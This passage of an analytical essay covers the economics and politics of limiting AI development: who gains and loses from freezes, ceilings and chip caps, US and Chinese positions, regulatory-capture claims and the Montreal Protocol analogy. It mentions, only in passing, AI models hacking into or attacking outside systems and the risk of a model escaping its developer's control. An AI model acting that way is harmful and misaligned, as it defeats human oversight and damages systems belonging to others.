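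The probabilities matter just as much. If Scher and colleagues are right that the present course carries a greater risk of both tyranny and extinction, control is better in every row of the table. If a limited form of control raised the chance of tyranny only from 1% to 2%, while cutting the risk of extinction to 1%, it would be worth having for any *v* above −3. Even someone who thought lasting tyranny was twice as bad as extinction, measured against a good future, should then accept it. Licensing large data centres could plausibly add that little risk of tyranny, but watching everyone's computer would probably add much more.

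## Who gains and who loses from limits on AI?

A few companies and governments would immediately lose a great deal from a limit on AI, while everybody would benefit from a lower chance of disaster. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why it is hard for such policies to succeed. A small group with a lot to lose will organise to protect itself, but in a very large group each person gains little from organising and can leave the work to others.

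Suppose a limit would cost each of five companies $50 billion a year, and lower the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth $100 a year to each of 8 billion people. The benefits would total $800 billion a year and the costs $250 billion, so the limit would be well worth having. But each company would have good reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up a weekend to campaign for $100 a year.

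The benefit of a limit is also harder to show than the losses. The companies can name the orders they lost, but if a limit works, no disaster happens, and its opponents can say there was never any danger.

Some of the harms are spread thinly too. A patient who gets a new drug five years later because of a limit on AI will probably never know it, and won't lobby against the limit. Companies that fight a limit to protect their profits are also defending the interests of such patients.

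### Freezes and ceilings

Limits also affect whether the leading company stays ahead. If a freeze makes every company stop where it is, the leader keeps its lead. If governments instead set a ceiling that nobody has reached yet, companies can keep improving until they reach it, so rivals can catch up. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some scale and a rival's score 80. A freeze keeps them at 100 and 80, while a ceiling of 110 eventually leaves both at 110.

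| Limit | Leading laboratory | Laboratory further behind | Chip makers and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | Keeps its lead | Stays behind | Lose training work but still serve users |
| Ceiling above the leader's level | Loses its lead in time | Catches up | Lose training work later |
| Compulsory audits | Pays a small share of its revenue | Pays a larger share | Hardly affected |
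| Cap on chip production | Keeps its stock of chips | Cannot buy enough chips to draw level | Lose the most |

A company or country can therefore sincerely want a limit and still reject the one its rival proposes.

### How much money is at stake?

Nvidia would lose more than almost any other company from a cap on chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for 93% of that revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia also has $390 billion of commitments to its suppliers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If governments capped chip production, the company might have to pay for parts it could not use.

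The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in that quarter, more than half the total. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in AI data centres. They would lose less from a limit on training than from a limit on chips, because they could still use their machines to run existing models for customers.

Lenders are in a similar position. In September 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds. The next month Meta sold $30 billion, and it also arranged about $27 billion of financing for one data centre in Louisiana through a venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Lenders receive the same repayment however capable the models become, so they could accept a ceiling on capability as long as the data centres stayed in use, but they would fear a rule that switched chips off.

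The laboratories' shareholders are betting on future models, and a long halt would make the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic hard to justify. OpenAI had about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. By September 2026 it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

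But a pause that bound every laboratory could save them money. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. If all the laboratories stopped training at once, each could save most of the research and training money and keep selling the models it had. Such an agreement would resemble a cartel's agreement to limit production, which is one reason competition law is an obstacle to a voluntary pause.

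Olson's theory predicts that companies with this much at stake would fight limits, and some have. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. They did so again, though less uniformly, on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Amodei's call for legislation that day, a memo from OpenAI's founders on shared limits, and support from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told the same outlet that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

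Leaders of AI laboratories who call for limits may believe what they say about the danger. They may also want to slow down but fear being the only ones to do so, a problem that a law binding everyone would solve. Or they may expect the rules to help them against competitors. One company can have all of these motives, and outsiders have to judge them from the rules it proposes.

### What does Washington want?

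The US government answered the September appeals with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies that train frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outsider should check it again, and a board committee should receive reports from all of them.

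The Accord sets no ceiling on compute or capability and creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Each could sign because the text leaves the main dispute open. It says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but not when.

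Congress had shown no more interest in a halt. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they created, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

The US government is a customer of AI companies as well as a possible regulator. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Leicht and Singer note that American AI companies have become central to promoting US national security, and that Anthropic's models still support the government's adoption of AI despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026. The contracts are small compared with the companies' other income, so the military probably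 cares more about them than the companies do. A government that relies on these models for defence is likely to ask for its armed forces to be exempt from limits, and a rival could hardly accept a limit with that exemption.

### Why do Chinese commentators distrust a slowdown?

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as fear-mongering. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all countries should promote "open and inclusive" development of AI and that confrontation would only hamper global governance. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see little difference between Amodei and the officials who reject a slowdown. The experts think both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks American companies are nervous about how fast Chinese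 models are improving and "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

A state newspaper chooses its experts, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what its officials privately think. Its argument still has some merit, because Amodei's plan would slow American laboratories while the United States kept restricting China's supply of chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their work, though only for weeks, which Ma did not expect any company to do.

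The article also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If that is right, a freeze on capability would leave China almost level with the United States. A freeze on chips would be much worse for China, because Chinese companies own little of the world's AI compute and a production cap would make it hard for them to catch up. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to prefer a limit on what models can do, even though a limit on chips is easier to check.

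Chinese companies would also lose from rules on who may download a model. Many of them publish their models' weights and compete on price, as JPMorgan observed in an analysis that Qi quotes. An American company that sells access to its models through its own servers could obey a rule against publishing dangerous weights with little change to its business.

### Suppliers, hosts and countries outside the race

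A cap on chips would fall heavily on a few countries that build no leading models. TSMC earned more than half of its 2025 revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. ASML and the South Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung would lose orders too. The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have some bargaining power, because a coalition could not control the supply of chips without them. But they have given way to American pressure before. The Dutch government has blocked ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019, although China was a large market.

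Countries that host data centres have more mixed interests. The United Arab Emirates hopes to become an AI power through its 5-gigawatt data centre project, so a limit would damage its national strategy. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, and the national grid operator had restricted new connections around Dublin for several years. Under a limit, Ireland would lose some investment but could more easily supply electricity to other users.

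Most states have no frontier AI industry to lose. They would gain as much safety from limits as the United States would, and their only losses might be slower progress or more expensive services. This helps explain why a country like Britain can favour an agreement more easily than the United States can. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the global pact that Hassabis endorsed.

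These states might still resent a freeze. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to give up nuclear weapons, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. India has refused to join since 1968, calling the treaty discriminatory. A freeze on AI would likewise divide the world into countries that already had powerful models and countries that could only rent them. Plan A's offers of data centres and a share of the wealth are meant to meet this complaint, but the two countries that gain most from the division would have to provide them.

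### Is it regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets regulators or lawmakers to serve its interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation, because rules can keep competitors out. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described the typical alliance behind regulation as one of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists made the moral case for banning alcohol sales on Sundays, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the bans because they brought in customers.

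Sacks accuses the large laboratories of being the bootleggers. He called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", arguing that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses with many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million of revenue would have to spend twice its revenue.

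Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, reserves its strictest requirements for developers that have more than $500 million of revenue and train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The exemption will also cover more dangerous models over time, as better algorithms reduce the compute they need. Lawmakers would then have to either lower the threshold, which would impose the costs Sacks describes on smaller companies, or leave those models exempt.

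*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked why companies need Washington's permission to slow down. Amodei's answer is that voluntary steps bind only the companies that take them, and that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which helped start the September debate, had been "orchestrated".

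Sacks has interests of his own. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. His investments don't make his argument about fixed costs wrong, and people without them share the worry. Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

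A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, is better evidence of what the company wants. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a court order. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

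Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft bill was too weak, nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Anthropic's version has no standards or licences for evaluators, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI and would not let the Commerce Department write stronger standards later.

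One clause of the draft has almost exactly the problem Olson described. It would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. A company's lawyers could give the judge a figure for its lost sales, but nobody would have to present evidence of the harm the model might do if it weren't blocked.

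Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety. But a demanding court procedure also has the legitimate purpose of preventing officials from halting a model to punish a company for its politics, and the Trump administration had already clashed with Anthropic. Hashim accepts that this risk was part of the motive and credits the draft with good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

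Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage that overrides state law, which its head of federal affairs admitted was "not precise enough". Its June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had said that overriding state law should be "surgical". In his outline six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for evaluators inside companies, a mandatory wait between models, and government power to block both the training and the release of models.

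The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against particular clauses, such as those on unlicensed evaluators and the override of state laws, which would help Anthropic whether or not they improved safety. It is weaker against the November plan as a whole, because the wait and the evaluators would restrict Anthropic first, and the company has begun to adopt both voluntarily. Large companies might still gain from the plan if small ones could not afford to comply. Congress can largely prevent that with exemptions and licensed auditors while keeping the limits.

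### What did $79 million buy in the midterms?

AI interests also tried to influence which lawmakers would write the rules. They funded *super PACs*, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The groups they funded spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

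Two networks funded the campaigning over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife also gave it large sums. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which campaigns for stricter safety rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

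The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Together they spent at least $21 million supporting and opposing him in the Democratic primary. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

They then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance observers told him that the public had turned against the industry. The most spent on such a race was $4.8 million, by Leading the Future's affiliates, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

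Some accounts of the election result combine AI and cryptocurrency spending, which makes them weaker evidence about AI than they seem. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side these industries backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, including the money for its most expensive defeats.

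The election probably made politicians less afraid of the industry's money. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left, and Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI leaders as a political liability. But the election was not a mandate for limits, since most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the side that wants more regulation. By the start of December, Congress had passed no new AI law, and the members elected in November do not take their seats until January.

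### Would public support survive a price?

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too quickly". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

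None of these results shows what people would give up for limits on AI. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, came closer by including a trade-off. In it, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But slower development is a small sacrifice, and it is not a sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast.

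Support for a policy can fall quickly when people have to pay for it. In a 2018 poll on climate change by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill, but only 23% would pay $40. Many people would face a similar choice over AI if a limit hurt their pensions, which hold shares in Nvidia and the cloud companies. The majority might be very different if a poll asked about a 10% fall in retirement savings, or the risk of war with a country that refused to comply, instead of whether AI is moving too fast.

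In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They were turning down construction jobs and tax revenue, so their votes are stronger evidence than answers to a pollster. But they were probably thinking more of their own electricity bills, water and noise than of superintelligence, and a company can build its data centre in another county. These neighbours organised because the burdens of AI are concentrated on them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that such a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

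The industry's own employees have more to lose, since many hold shares in their employers and a slowdown could cost them a good deal of money. In July more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the AI Futures Project quotes the letter. People could sign this request for the means to slow down without agreeing on when to use them, or on whom.

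### How the chemical industry changed sides

Limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, also meant protecting everyone at the expense of a handful of companies. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1980 American producers and users formed an alliance to oppose further regulation. Around the same time DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes because it saw no market for them.

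In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The next year DuPont announced that it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and the industry's alliance supported international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out until March 1988, when a NASA-led panel found that ozone was thinning over populated countries too. Within days, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

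Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected the United States of wanting a treaty to limit CFCs because DuPont had secretly developed substitutes. DuPont did expect to profit from replacing CFCs. The treaty worked anyway, and the suspicion faded as European companies developed substitutes too. China and India joined after 1990, when richer countries created a fund to help poorer ones pay for the switch to substitutes.

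In 2026, AI models attacked outside systems. The alarming reports of these incidents swayed employees and chief executives within months but have not yet swayed Congress. AI companies lack an equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, a product that would earn as much as more powerful models without the danger. Existing models and specialised systems could partly fill that role, especially for chip makers and cloud companies, which earn money whenever anyone uses a model. The adjustment would still be far larger than DuPont's, because CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while data centres bring in 93% of Nvidia's.
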